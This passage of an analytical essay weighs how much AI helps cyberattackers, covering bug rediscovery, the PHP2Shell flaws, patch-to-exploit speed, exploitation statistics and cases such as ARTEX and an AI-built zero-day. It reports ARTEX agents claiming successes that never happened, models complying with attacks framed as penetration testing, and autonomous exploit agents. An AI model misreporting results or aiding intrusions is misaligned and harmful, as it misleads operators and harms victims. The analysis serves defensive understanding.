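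But running many intrusions at once can make it harder for a state to stay hidden. Google found that the agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" because they leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. If each of ten intrusions has an independent 5% chance of exposing the zero-day, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. If the agents' traces raise the risk to 15% each, the chance is 80%. A criminal who wants a quick payment might accept that risk, but a spy who hopes to remain in a ministry's network for years probably wouldn't, at least until agents leave fewer traces.

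Attackers other than states can also run parallel attacks. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the FBI warned that a public framework called ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once.

When a bug is already public, an attacker who writes an exploit faster finds more targets still unpatched. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that Google thinks models are especially effective with patched bugs, because the attacker can concentrate on a few sources, such as the code before and after the fix. A zero-day search has to cover much more. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable organisations install a patch each week. A team that needs 14 days to write an exploit finds 25% of the original targets still vulnerable, while a team that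 needs two days finds 82%. Here a sevenfold speed-up gives the attacker more than three times as many targets. For a state that mainly exploits n-days, AI's largest benefit could come from exploiting known bugs before they are patched rather than from finding new ones.

All of these results depend on invented figures for how attackers divide their time. A service that already has a stock of unused exploits might spend almost no time on discovery in a given operation, while a service trying to get into an unfamiliar device might spend most of its time on discovery. No state publishes real figures that could replace the 40, 20 and 40 days.

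### Why the estimate for states is weaker

The estimates of how much AI helps novices are imprecise, but they come from trials with comparison groups. No public trial has tested state hackers. An intelligence service could test its own operators with and without AI, but it would have little reason to publish the results.

Outsiders see the operations that go wrong or that use monitored services. Google can examine misuse of Gemini, and Anthropic can examine misuse of Claude, but neither can watch a model on someone else's machine as closely. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă* describes how the espionage group UNC6508 installed a local model on computers it had broken into, so commercial providers could not see its prompts. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's misuse data, concluded that the data probably understate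 what the most capable attackers are doing. That seems right, because a careful intelligence service has good reasons to keep its best work off an American company's servers.

The public record is also mostly about the West's adversaries. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, a Global Times article, cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency deploy Mythos for offensive operations and had placed engineers inside the agency. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the story, and it notes that the engineers' role in active operations was unclear. If the report is correct, at least one state has the restricted model and help from the people who built it, so its conditions would be closer to those that produced the published finds than the conditions of any attacker in Google's reports.

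Zero-day counts can't show how much AI helps states. They include only detected zero-days, and Charrier and colleagues think the counts miss some attacks on edge devices, where state groups concentrate. The counts for individual states are also small. Even with perfect detection, a rise from 10 zero-days one year to 20 the next would not quite be statistically significant, assuming the number varied only by chance around a steady rate. AI could therefore double a state's output without the change showing clearly in a single year's count. Similarly, a drop from five North Korean zero-days in 2024 to none in 2025 would be weak evidence about North Korea's ability.

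## Does finding and patching bugs with AI help or hinder attackers?

When defenders use AI to find and patch a bug, they close a hole that attackers may already be using or might have found later. But attackers can also use the patch to see where the hole was, which helps them break into systems whose owners haven't installed it. Whether patching helps or hinders attackers overall depends mainly on how likely they were to find the bug themselves and how fast people install the patch.

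### How often do two people find the same bug?

Patching a bug hinders only attackers who already have it or would have found it. The benefit of patching therefore depends on the rediscovery rate, and two well-known studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of that rate.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had built up between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders made public about 5.7% of the underlying bugs over a typical year, and less than 1% over 90 days. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. They estimated that 15–20% had a second, independent discoverer within a year. For Android, the figure had already reached about 20% after 90 days.

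The two teams measured different things. Ablon and Bogart studied bugs that had stayed secret long enough for professionals to build exploits from them, so the easiest ones to find were probably missing. They also couldn't detect a second discoverer who kept quiet, such as another intelligence service. Herr and his co-authors studied popular programs that many people search at once, partly because vendors pay for reports. Their data included only reported bugs, which favours bugs that are easy to find. Their count can also miss rediscoveries, because once a vendor fixes a bug, people who would have found it later never report it.

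A defender needs to know the chance that an attacker has, or will find, the particular bug the defender is about to fix, and neither figure quite measures that. RAND's rate is the better starting point for bugs in a state's secret stockpile, and the higher rate is the better one for bugs in heavily searched software.

The number of bugs fixed doesn't show how much attackers are hindered either, because that depends on how many bugs there were to find. Suppose an attacker holds one Firefox bug, and all the bugs are equally easy to find. Mozilla's 271 fixes would have a 90% chance of including it if Firefox had 300 such bugs, but only a 5% chance if it had 5,000.

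### Does sharing a model lead people to the same bugs?

AI could make rediscovery more common by letting more people search for bugs and by leading them to the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and a defender and an attacker each find 20. If they search independently, the defender's patches remove about four of the attacker's bugs. If both use a model that can find only 40 of the 100, the patches remove about ten. The patches don't remove any bugs the attacker finds among the other 60 by using a different model or good human researchers.

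Two people with the same model won't necessarily find the same bugs. In Heelan's easier test, o3 found the known bug in 8% of runs, so two people who each ran it once would both find the bug less than 1% of the time. If each ran it 36 times, both would find it about 90% of the time. Cheaper computing can therefore make rediscovery more likely even if the models don't improve.

People also copy each other's methods. PentesterLab (2026) describes a researcher who took a prompt that had found a serious WordPress flaw, changed the target to another product, JFrog Artifactory, and got a complete attack from OpenAI's Codex agent four hours later. An attacker could reuse the same prompt. But this case doesn't show how often two such searches find the same bug. PHP is the most useful recent example of that.

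### The PHP flaws

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), every installation that serves web requests was at risk.

Two security firms, California-based Calif and Google-owned Wiz, reported the flaws. OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026) relays both firms' timelines. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) gives OpenAI's account, which differs slightly. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* covers the days around the release, drawing on the PHP Foundation's own review, and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports what Amazon saw in that period.

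| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins auditing PHP with OpenAI's models | OpenAI, via Tom's Hardware |
| 1 August | Calif's Ryan Austin finds several possible attacks | Calif, via OKdiario |
| 11 August | Calif reports one flaw to PHP | Calif, via OKdiario |
| 19 August | Wiz finds its first flaw | Wiz, via OKdiario |
| 21 August | Calif sends PHP a second report | Calif, via OKdiario |
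| 24 August | Wiz reports to PHP | Wiz, via OKdiario |
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy server | Amazon, via Infosecurity Magazine |
| 20 October | The flaws' CVE numbers leak, and Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack | PHP Foundation, via Fastly |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches | PHP Foundation, via Fastly |

Wiz's first find came 18 days after Calif's, and its report came 13 days after Calif's. OpenAI dates Calif's discovery to 11 August and says its own researchers found the flaw the same day. Those researchers were working in the same programme as Calif, so their find was hardly independent.

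Calif and Wiz, which reached the same bug, both appear to have used GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz used that model and Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026), though it gives Gemini most of the credit. Accounts of Calif's tools conflict. Austin says he used no special models or tools that others couldn't get, while VietNamNet's *Công ty của kỹ sư người Việt phát hiện lỗ hổng* says an unreleased OpenAI model helped with the exploitation work.

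The accounts disagree on whether the firms found the same flaws. OKdiario reports that Wiz found the same ones independently, whereas Tom's Hardware describes Wiz's find as an additional vulnerability. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but hadn't seen how anyone could exploit it. Teams looking for dangerous bugs in PHP might have converged on that weakness with any good model. The case is consistent with AI making rediscovery more common, but it doesn't show how much of any overlap came from a shared model and how much from several strong teams searching the same famous program in the same month.

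The attempt on Amazon's decoy server raises the more worrying possibility that an attacker had found the flaws independently. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them. Several companies and the PHP developers knew about the flaws, so a leak is at least as plausible as a rediscovery.

PHP was patched 71 days after Calif's first report. If the rediscovery rate is constant, RAND's 90-day figure implies less than a 1% chance that an outsider would find and publish the bug in that time, and the Android figure implies about 16%. VietNamNet reports that the fix touched nearly 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). AI had shortened the search for a working attack to about two weeks, and most of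 the remaining delay came from repairing the program.

Tom's Hardware questions whether the search was worth doing, since without AI perhaps nobody would ever have exploited the flaws, and they would have been harmless. Wiz's researchers partly agree, saying in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) that a working attack was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and that AI lowered the barrier. But AI lowers it for anyone with a comparable model. If Austin is right that he used ordinary tools, leaving the flaws alone would have protected PHP users only until an attacker tried the same thing.

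### From patch to attack

An attacker who wants to exploit a newly patched bug can compare the program before and after the patch, and the changed lines usually lead to the flaw. This used to take an expert a lot of time, but it can now be quick. Some of these patches fix bugs that defenders found with AI.

For example, the security company Hacktron used an AI research agent to find CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access and support software that let an outsider run commands without logging in. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

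There is no mention in that account of the attackers using AI. The harm came because a defender's discovery became public before everyone had patched the flaw, and the same attacks could have followed if a human researcher had found it. Without Hacktron, though, those six groups would have had no disclosure to work from that week, and it is unclear whether any of them would have found the flaw later. AI-found bugs may also be unusually attractive to attackers. According to Google, half of the vulnerabilities it identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google thinks the difference largely reflects what research programmes direct their agents to examine.

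In the PaperCut case, by contrast, AI helped on the attackers' side. PaperCut is software that offices use to manage printers. In August its maker disclosed two flaws that together let an outsider take over the server. Hindustan Times says security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day. Four days after disclosure an attacker was hitting organisations on a large scale, probably with AI's help in writing the exploit and choosing targets, according to research that Google cites and Mynavi News (2026) summarises. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, cite a report that this attacker used hundreds of AI agents, got the first break-in in under four hours and compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries. (The four hours presumably run from the start of the attacker's work, not from disclosure.)

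In November, Google described an autonomous system, exploit_agent, that handles the whole sequence from patch to attack. Google's researchers found it on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. According to Hindustan Times, it ran around the clock, and the server also held data stolen from victims. But it was labeled a "pilot" in its configuration, according to Help Net Security, and the published accounts don't include how many sites it broke into or how many of its exploits worked.

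That last number matters because many AI-written exploits don't work. After PHP released its fix, people published hundreds of supposed exploits that failed, and defenders had to test them while watching for real attacks. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security, quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), says most of the public exploits don't work reliably on real systems. One obstacle is a standard protection that randomises where a program is loaded in memory. A novice who downloads such an exploit may waste a day on it, which is another case of negative uplift.

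Even a working exploit may need expert adaptation before it can be used against a particular site. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* tested whether five models could adapt a working PHP exploit to an isolated copy of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The open-weight GLM 5.3 still hadn't broken into the remote server after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the exploit's first step. The test covered only one target, with one result for each model.

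A huge number of exploitation attempts followed, but few are known to have succeeded. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had seen millions of attempts soon after the release. These counts overstate the danger because they include scanning by defenders. About a third of the PHP2Shell-branded traffic that Fastly recorded was labeled defensive by its senders. CISA added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities within about a week, and Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that a researcher confirmed code execution on decoy servers. Yet about three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. More may emerge, since companies often discover or announce a breach months later.

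WordPress fared worse in July. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes how the company found a flaw of similar severity with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for $25. The company withheld the details over a weekend so that sites could update, but Calif and Hacktron each reproduced the full attack in that time. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) describes attackers later leaving hidden back doors on vulnerable servers. Withholding technical details gives defenders little extra time if the patch is public and a capable model can work out the attack from it.

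### What if both sides speed up equally?

Cosandal and colleagues built a mathematical model in which AI can change the balance between attackers and defenders even if it makes both twice as fast.

In the model, new bugs appear at a steady average rate. A defender finds each one after a random delay, adds it to a queue and patches the bugs one at a time, in the order of discovery. Attackers also find the bugs. Each active attacker attracts others at a rate λ, and exploits the bug and leaves at a rate θ, so the number of attackers on an unpatched bug tends to grow at the rate λ − θ. The outcome is the average number of times attackers exploit a bug before the defender patches it.

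That average stays finite only if the crowd grows more slowly than both the rate at which the defender discovers bugs and the spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new bugs appear. If the crowd grows faster than either, the average becomes infinite. This can happen without every bug being attacked endlessly, because a few bugs stay open for a very long time and their crowds grow so large that they dominate the average.

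The table's middle column shows Cosandal and colleagues' own example of AI doubling both sides. The last column applies their formula to a slightly different case.

| | Without AI | Attraction, discovery and patching double | Attackers also finish twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the crowd (λ − θ) | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Defender's discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
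| Average exploits per bug | 34 | Infinite | About 6.6 |

In the middle column, the attraction rate λ doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 but θ stays at 0.25, so the crowd's growth rate rises almost fourfold. The defender's discovery rate only doubles, and the crowd overtakes it. The result depends heavily on what "equal" means. If AI also lets each attacker finish and leave in half the time, the average falls from 34 to about 6.6. If every rate doubles, including the rate at which new bugs appear, the average stays at 34 because everything happens at twice the speed.

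In the model, a defender who speeds up only patching, or only discovery, can still lose to a growing crowd of attackers. But Cosandal and colleagues chose its numbers for illustration and didn't fit them to data. An endless crowd is also unrealistic. They offer another version in which interest in a bug fades after attackers discover it, and in that version the average cannot become infinite.

The assumptions about patches matter more to whether defensive work helps attackers. In the model, a finished patch ends all exploitation at once, and attackers learn nothing from it. There is no n-day stage, when some users have patched and others haven't. Attackers and defenders also find bugs independently, so the model can't represent both sides finding the same bugs because they use the same AI system. Letting attackers learn from public patches would make the defender's position worse, while letting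 both sides find the same bugs would make each patch more valuable.

### Who gains from a patch?

A simple comparison brings the two effects together. Let *r* be the chance that an attacker has the bug or would find it if defenders left it alone, and *V*₀ the number of victims if so. Let *e* be the chance that somebody builds a working exploit after disclosure, and *V*ₙ the number of victims among those who haven't patched by then. Finding and fixing the bug reduces the expected number of victims if

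*r* × *V*₀ > *e* × *V*ₙ

A hypothetical bug affects 10,000 organisations. An attacker who found it in secret would break into 500 of them. After disclosure, there is a 50% chance of a working exploit, and attackers with one get into 2% of the organisations still unpatched. Disclosure therefore leads to five expected victims if automatic updates leave only 500 organisations unpatched, and 70 if 7,000 are unpatched.

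At RAND's one-year rediscovery rate of 5.7%, leaving the bug unpatched for a year gives about 28 expected victims, and at a rate of 20% it gives 100. Patching is worth it at either rate if updates are fast, but only at the higher rate if they are slow, so in that case the answer depends on the old disagreement about how often bugs are rediscovered. A longer period favours patching, because over five years the chance of rediscovery at RAND's rate rises to about 25%, or 127 expected victims. However, systems that nobody updates would also remain exposed to the published bug for those five years.

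AI bug-finding therefore hurts attackers most clearly in browsers and cloud services. Browsers mostly update themselves. Cloud providers often fix flaws on their own servers without publishing a CVE, according to Google, so outsiders have no patch to study. The worst cases are devices and programs that no longer receive updates. At the time of the PHP release, 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of their owners could get a fix from another supplier, and Help Net Security reports that Cloudflare gave all its customers rules to block the known attacks. Many others will stay vulnerable for years to a flaw that is now public.

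A state with a stock of zero-days has the most to lose from patches, especially if it finds bugs with the same models as the defenders. But the public AI campaigns have mostly searched open-source programs rather than the security appliances and edge devices that state groups favour, so they may not affect much of a state's stock. BeyondTrust's remote-access software is closer to what states want, so finds like Hacktron's probably hurt them more than another Firefox fix would. States can also exploit new n-days before their targets patch, and they have the staff to adapt an exploit that doesn't work at first.

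Disclosure is often a net gain for criminal groups, which usually have fewer secret bugs to lose and can make money from any victim who is slow to patch. Novices have no zero-days, so they lose nothing directly when a bug is patched. An n-day helps them only once somebody packages a reliable exploit or a model can adapt one for them. In October, the open-weight models in Hacktron's test couldn't adapt an exploit for PHP. If open-weight models keep catching up as they have so far, they may be able to do so while many of the unsupported servers are still online.

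## Do records of real attacks show uplift?

If AI were helping attackers a great deal, the effect should eventually appear in records of exploited vulnerabilities. Garrity of VulnCheck checked 1,061 disclosed vulnerabilities that people had found with AI's help and counted 14 (1.3%) that attackers had exploited by mid-2026. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, is about 0.8% to 2.2%. VulnCheck's rate for all vulnerabilities was 1.4%, so Garrity saw no sign that AI-found flaws are unusually likely to be exploited.

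Garrity merged the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's list of AI-assisted discoveries with his own list of CVEs that credit Anthropic. The merged list includes only flaws for which someone publicly credited AI, and CVE records have no standard field for that credit. If another 1,000 AI-found flaws went uncredited and unexploited, the true exploitation rate would be 0.7%. The affected products include Microsoft Windows, the Linux kernel and BeyondTrust's remote-access software. VulnCheck saw attackers try four of the 14 flaws on its decoy servers.

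The 1.3% and 1.4% are hard to compare because the 1.4% counts old vulnerabilities as well as new ones. It is the 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its KEV list in the first half of 2026, divided by the number of new CVEs in those months (about 35,000, working back from the rate). Of the 495, 148 had been public for more than a year. Leaving those out cuts the rate to 1.0% at most, and counting only the 200 or so flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication gives 0.6%. So attackers may have used AI-found flaws up to twice as often as other recent flaws. But Garrity doesn't give the ages of the flaws on the AI list, and the older ones have had longer to attract attackers.

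### Why the 1.3% doesn't measure uplift

Even a perfect version of this comparison wouldn't measure uplift, because the list covers bugs that defenders found and omits those that attackers find with AI. Suppose a criminal group finds and uses ten zero-days with a model's help. Investigators later discover the flaws in the ordinary way, nobody credits AI, and the rate stays at 1.3%. Now suppose that no attacker uses AI, but attackers read the public advisories and exploit 50 of the 1,061 flaws by hand. The rate rises to 4.7%, although the attackers' only help came from the advisories that defenders published.

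The rate also falls when defenders search more thoroughly. If they find another 5,000 obscure bugs that no attacker wants, it drops to 0.2%, even though attackers are as dangerous as before.

### Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities

A count of exploited vulnerabilities that ignores who found them avoids part of this problem. Google published one on 30 September, covering January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security, and exploitation rose as well:

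| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates high-risk | 28 | 75 |

The rise in the total is too large to be chance. At the 2025 rate, there would have been about 85 exploited vulnerabilities in eight months, and random variation alone would rarely push the count above 105.

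The zero-day figures are less clear. An average of 11 over eight months makes about 88 zero-days, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that 22 of them came in August. That leaves a little over 9 a month for January to July, which random variation could easily produce from a steady rate of 8. (Google's record year, 2023, averaged 8.3.)

Zero-days don't appear independently, since one group's campaign or one vendor's batch of disclosures can add several at once. Google warns that both can sway the monthly counts, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). This clustering could help explain August's 22 zero-days. If zero-days appeared independently at a rate of 8 a month, a month with 22 would occur about once in 30,000 months.

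Other records show a smaller rise or none. In late July, Carrier Management (2026) reported that CISA's KEV catalogue showed no increase in exploited vulnerabilities that year. But CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck saw attackers use on its decoy servers in the first half of the year. VulnCheck's own list grew 10% faster than in the previous six months, but the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication was about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) identified 73 high-impact vulnerabilities, 14% fewer than in July. This doesn't directly contradict Google's August figure, because Recorded Future counts flaws that companies should fix urgently, and many of those aren't zero-days.

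Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026), which covers Google's November report, repeats the series to August. Exploitation has continued since then, in cases such as two Citrix NetScaler zero-days in September and the PHP flaws in October, but these individual cases don't show whether it kept rising.

### What else could explain the rise?

Attackers had many more published flaws to choose from in 2026, though much of the increase was in bugs that few attackers would want. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) relays Google's warning that automated CVE assignment can inflate the count. Google saw no exploited zero-days among about 5,000 CVEs in the Linux kernel. In July, Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 vulnerabilities in its Chrome browser. But monthly disclosures of flaws that Google rates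 high-risk also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August, so attackers got more useful n-days. If defenders' AI tools found many of those, AI contributed to the rise in attacks without any attacker using it.

Better detection can also raise the count, because an exploited vulnerability enters the record only when somebody notices the attack. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw on VulnCheck's list. Garrity links an earlier jump, which began in 2024, to WordPress security companies assigning many more CVEs to plug-ins. Attackers may already have been exploiting those plug-ins before the flaws had CVEs.

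Reporting delays work in the opposite direction. Evidence of an attack often surfaces months later, so counts for the most recent months are incomplete and the true rise may be larger than in Google's figures. VulnCheck found that the median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Some attackers are probably getting faster, but a surge of new CVEs also lowers the median, because more of the flaws available to attackers are young. Meanwhile, the share exploited by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

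Attackers also changed targets. A third of the vulnerabilities VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the programs that run websites. That is a larger share than usual. There were also 28 in AI software, such as tools for building agents. When companies rush to install new and poorly secured software, attackers can exploit more flaws without becoming more skilled.

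The remaining explanation, which Google favours, is that attackers are using AI. Google attributes most of the growth to n-days and says it is "possible" that attackers find AI more useful for turning patches into exploits than for discovering zero-days, according to TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026). The published averages only just support the claim about n-days. The total rose by about 7 a month and zero-days by 3, so n-days account for a little over half of the increase, assuming that Google's total includes the zero-days. The claim about AI is an inference from this pattern. It fits cases such as PaperCut and the exploit_agent system, but Google hasn't shown that AI had a part in most of the additional n-day attacks.

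Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted by ITPro, offers two possible explanations for why zero-days have risen only slightly. Either models aren't yet good enough to find important zero-days at scale, or attackers are using AI to find them and keeping them quiet. He thinks the second is less likely because so many researchers are looking for the same flaws. The first is hard to accept for the best models, given what defenders have found with them. But the models attackers had in early 2026 could have been too weak, or attackers could have lacked the skill to use them well.

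### What a rise or a flat count can show

We would expect exploited vulnerabilities to rise if AI gave attackers substantial uplift, but the size of the rise doesn't show how much uplift any attacker got. Google recorded about 56 more exploited vulnerabilities than the 2025 rate would have produced. AI could have increased every attacker's output by two-thirds, or tripled the output of a third of attackers without affecting the rest. The same rise could also have happened without any help from AI, if detection improved and attackers took advantage of more disclosures.

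A flat count can also hide a lot of uplift. Suppose a tenth of the exploited vulnerabilities come from attackers who use AI, and AI doubles those attackers' output. The expected total over eight months rises from 85 to 93, an increase too small to distinguish from normal variation. AI might also let attackers replace scarce zero-days with quickly made n-day exploits, which would keep the zero-day count down even though AI was helping them.

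These lists count each vulnerability once, however many victims it has. The two PaperCut flaws add two to the total whether attackers break into four installations or 440. If AI mainly lets attackers use the same flaws against more organisations, as seemed possible from the arithmetic for state operations, most of its effect won't appear in a KEV list.

A flat count rules out some strong claims. If AI had made most attackers ten times as productive at exploiting new flaws by the spring of 2026, VulnCheck would hardly have seen about the same number of early exploitations, roughly 200, as in the two previous years. But that evidence ends in June, so it can't rule out a large change after the attack framework ARTEX came out in July.

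### The criminal zero-day of May 2026

Unlike a count, individual cases can show what AI did in an attack. On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit it had found that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups had been planning to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, but the attackers still needed a valid username and password for each target.

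Google inferred the use of AI from the code. The exploit was a Python script full of tutorial-style explanatory notes, with detailed help menus and textbook formatting. It also included an apparently made-up severity score. A criminal writing a private attack tool has little reason to give it an official-looking score, so the score is fairly convincing evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script.

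The script is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because someone who found it by reading the code could have had a model write the same script afterwards. Google has "high confidence" that AI supported both the discovery and the exploit, partly because the flaw came from a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which older scanning tools tend to miss and language models are good at noticing. But human reviewers also find such mistakes. Google may have better evidence that it hasn't published, since it withheld how it found the exploit, the name of the tool and the identity of the groups, according to CyberScoop.

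Without AI, these groups could still have attacked. Google counted nine zero-days used by criminals seeking money in 2025, and it called the groups in this case prominent. They might have found the flaw themselves, bought another one or used n-days. AI may have saved them weeks of work or given them a zero-day they couldn't otherwise have afforded, but Google hasn't published anything that shows which.

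The attack may not have succeeded. Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented its use, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that mistakes in the attackers' implementation probably got in the way. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told CyberScoop that the case was "probably the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, since an attacker could easily have removed the notes and the invented score, but we can't tell from one known case how many others there are.

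### More than 600 firewalls without an exploit

Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) is the clearest account of a low-skilled attacker using AI. It describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker looked for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the firewalls themselves.

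The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the campaign and write its software. Some AI-written scripts sorted the settings and passwords taken from the firewalls, and others mapped the networks behind them. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get further in. The attacker stole the entire database of user credentials at several organisations. The attacker also targeted backup systems, which criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

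The attacker mostly failed at anything harder. The models produced technically correct commands, but the attacker couldn't compile an exploit, work out why one had failed, or adapt when a network differed from the plan. In their notes, the attacker recorded patched services and closed ports, and described one victim's main systems as "well-protected". When an attack stalled, the attacker moved on to an easier target. This resembles RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots, in which AI helped novices get started but almost nobody finished the harder attacks.

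Amazon judges that such a campaign would previously have needed a significantly larger and more skilled team. This is an expert opinion rather than a comparison of attacks with and without AI, and it is more convincing for some parts of the campaign than for others. People with little skill could already run software that tries common passwords on thousands of machines, so the attacker might have got into many of the same firewalls without AI. Sorting the stolen data from hundreds of devices and moving into the victims' internal networks would have been much harder for one person with low-to-medium skill. In this campaign, AI probably helped most after the break-ins, by letting the attacker handle more victims.

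The attacker may also have had a ready-made AI tool. SC Media UK's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks* reports that 21 internet addresses ran CyberStrikeAI, a free platform that combines more than 100 security tools with an AI model, and that one of them had communicated with the breached firewalls. If the attacker used it, some of the help came from the people who built the platform. The right baseline for measuring what the AI model added would then be the same tools without the model.

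In either case, the attacker gained access to hundreds of networks, but the attack added no firewall vulnerability to any KEV list. The attacker needed only weak passwords, so Firefox fixes and FFmpeg bugs are irrelevant to this kind of attack.

### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

ARTEX appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 as a free tool for penetration testers. The user must connect it to an outside AI model and type a goal in plain language. AI agents then scan the target, look for weaknesses and exploit them. Its developer removed it in October after attackers adopted it, but copies still circulate. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using it around the world since at least August, as Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports.

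According to the FBI, some intrusions went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. The attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which didn't visibly refuse requests that the user described as penetration testing. Restrictions on the strongest American models would therefore do little to stop these attacks.

At least one account of the largest incident describes attempted sign-ins as successful ones. Attackers who had compromised ConnectWise's cloud backup service went after its customers. Infosecurity Magazine says this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) says the attackers tried to sign in to that many. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) also describes attempts, and adds that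 the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, or 7% of the total. A Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine, or about 4.5%.

We can't measure uplift from those success rates without knowing how the group would have done without ARTEX. To use invented numbers, if Vapor Panda could have attacked 20 organisations by hand and got into 30% of them, it would have had six victims. With ARTEX, it got into a much smaller share of its targets but had at least nine victims. If its success rate by hand had been 50% instead, ARTEX would have left it slightly worse off.

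The known users also do little to support the FBI's claim that ARTEX works for people with minimal expertise. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda had skilled staff before ARTEX existed. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026), the ConnectWise attackers used ARTEX partly to automate password guessing, at up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Older software can do that too, so ARTEX's contribution may have been to connect the steps and run them quickly.

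A gang in South Korea could be a better example. Police there arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations that stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. If the suspects had little hacking experience, the case would be strong evidence that AI can give unskilled people substantial uplift. iAfrica doesn't report how skilled they were or what attacks they had managed before.

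ARTEX is spreading. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that Censys, which scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control page open to the public. About 650 of them had identical set-ups in two blocks of addresses, which leaves roughly 815 that look distinct. Some may belong to legitimate testers. Researchers at Check Point found that ARTEX agents can run large attacks for a few hundred dollars, but they still fail and sometimes report successes that never happened.

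### Which attackers get noticed

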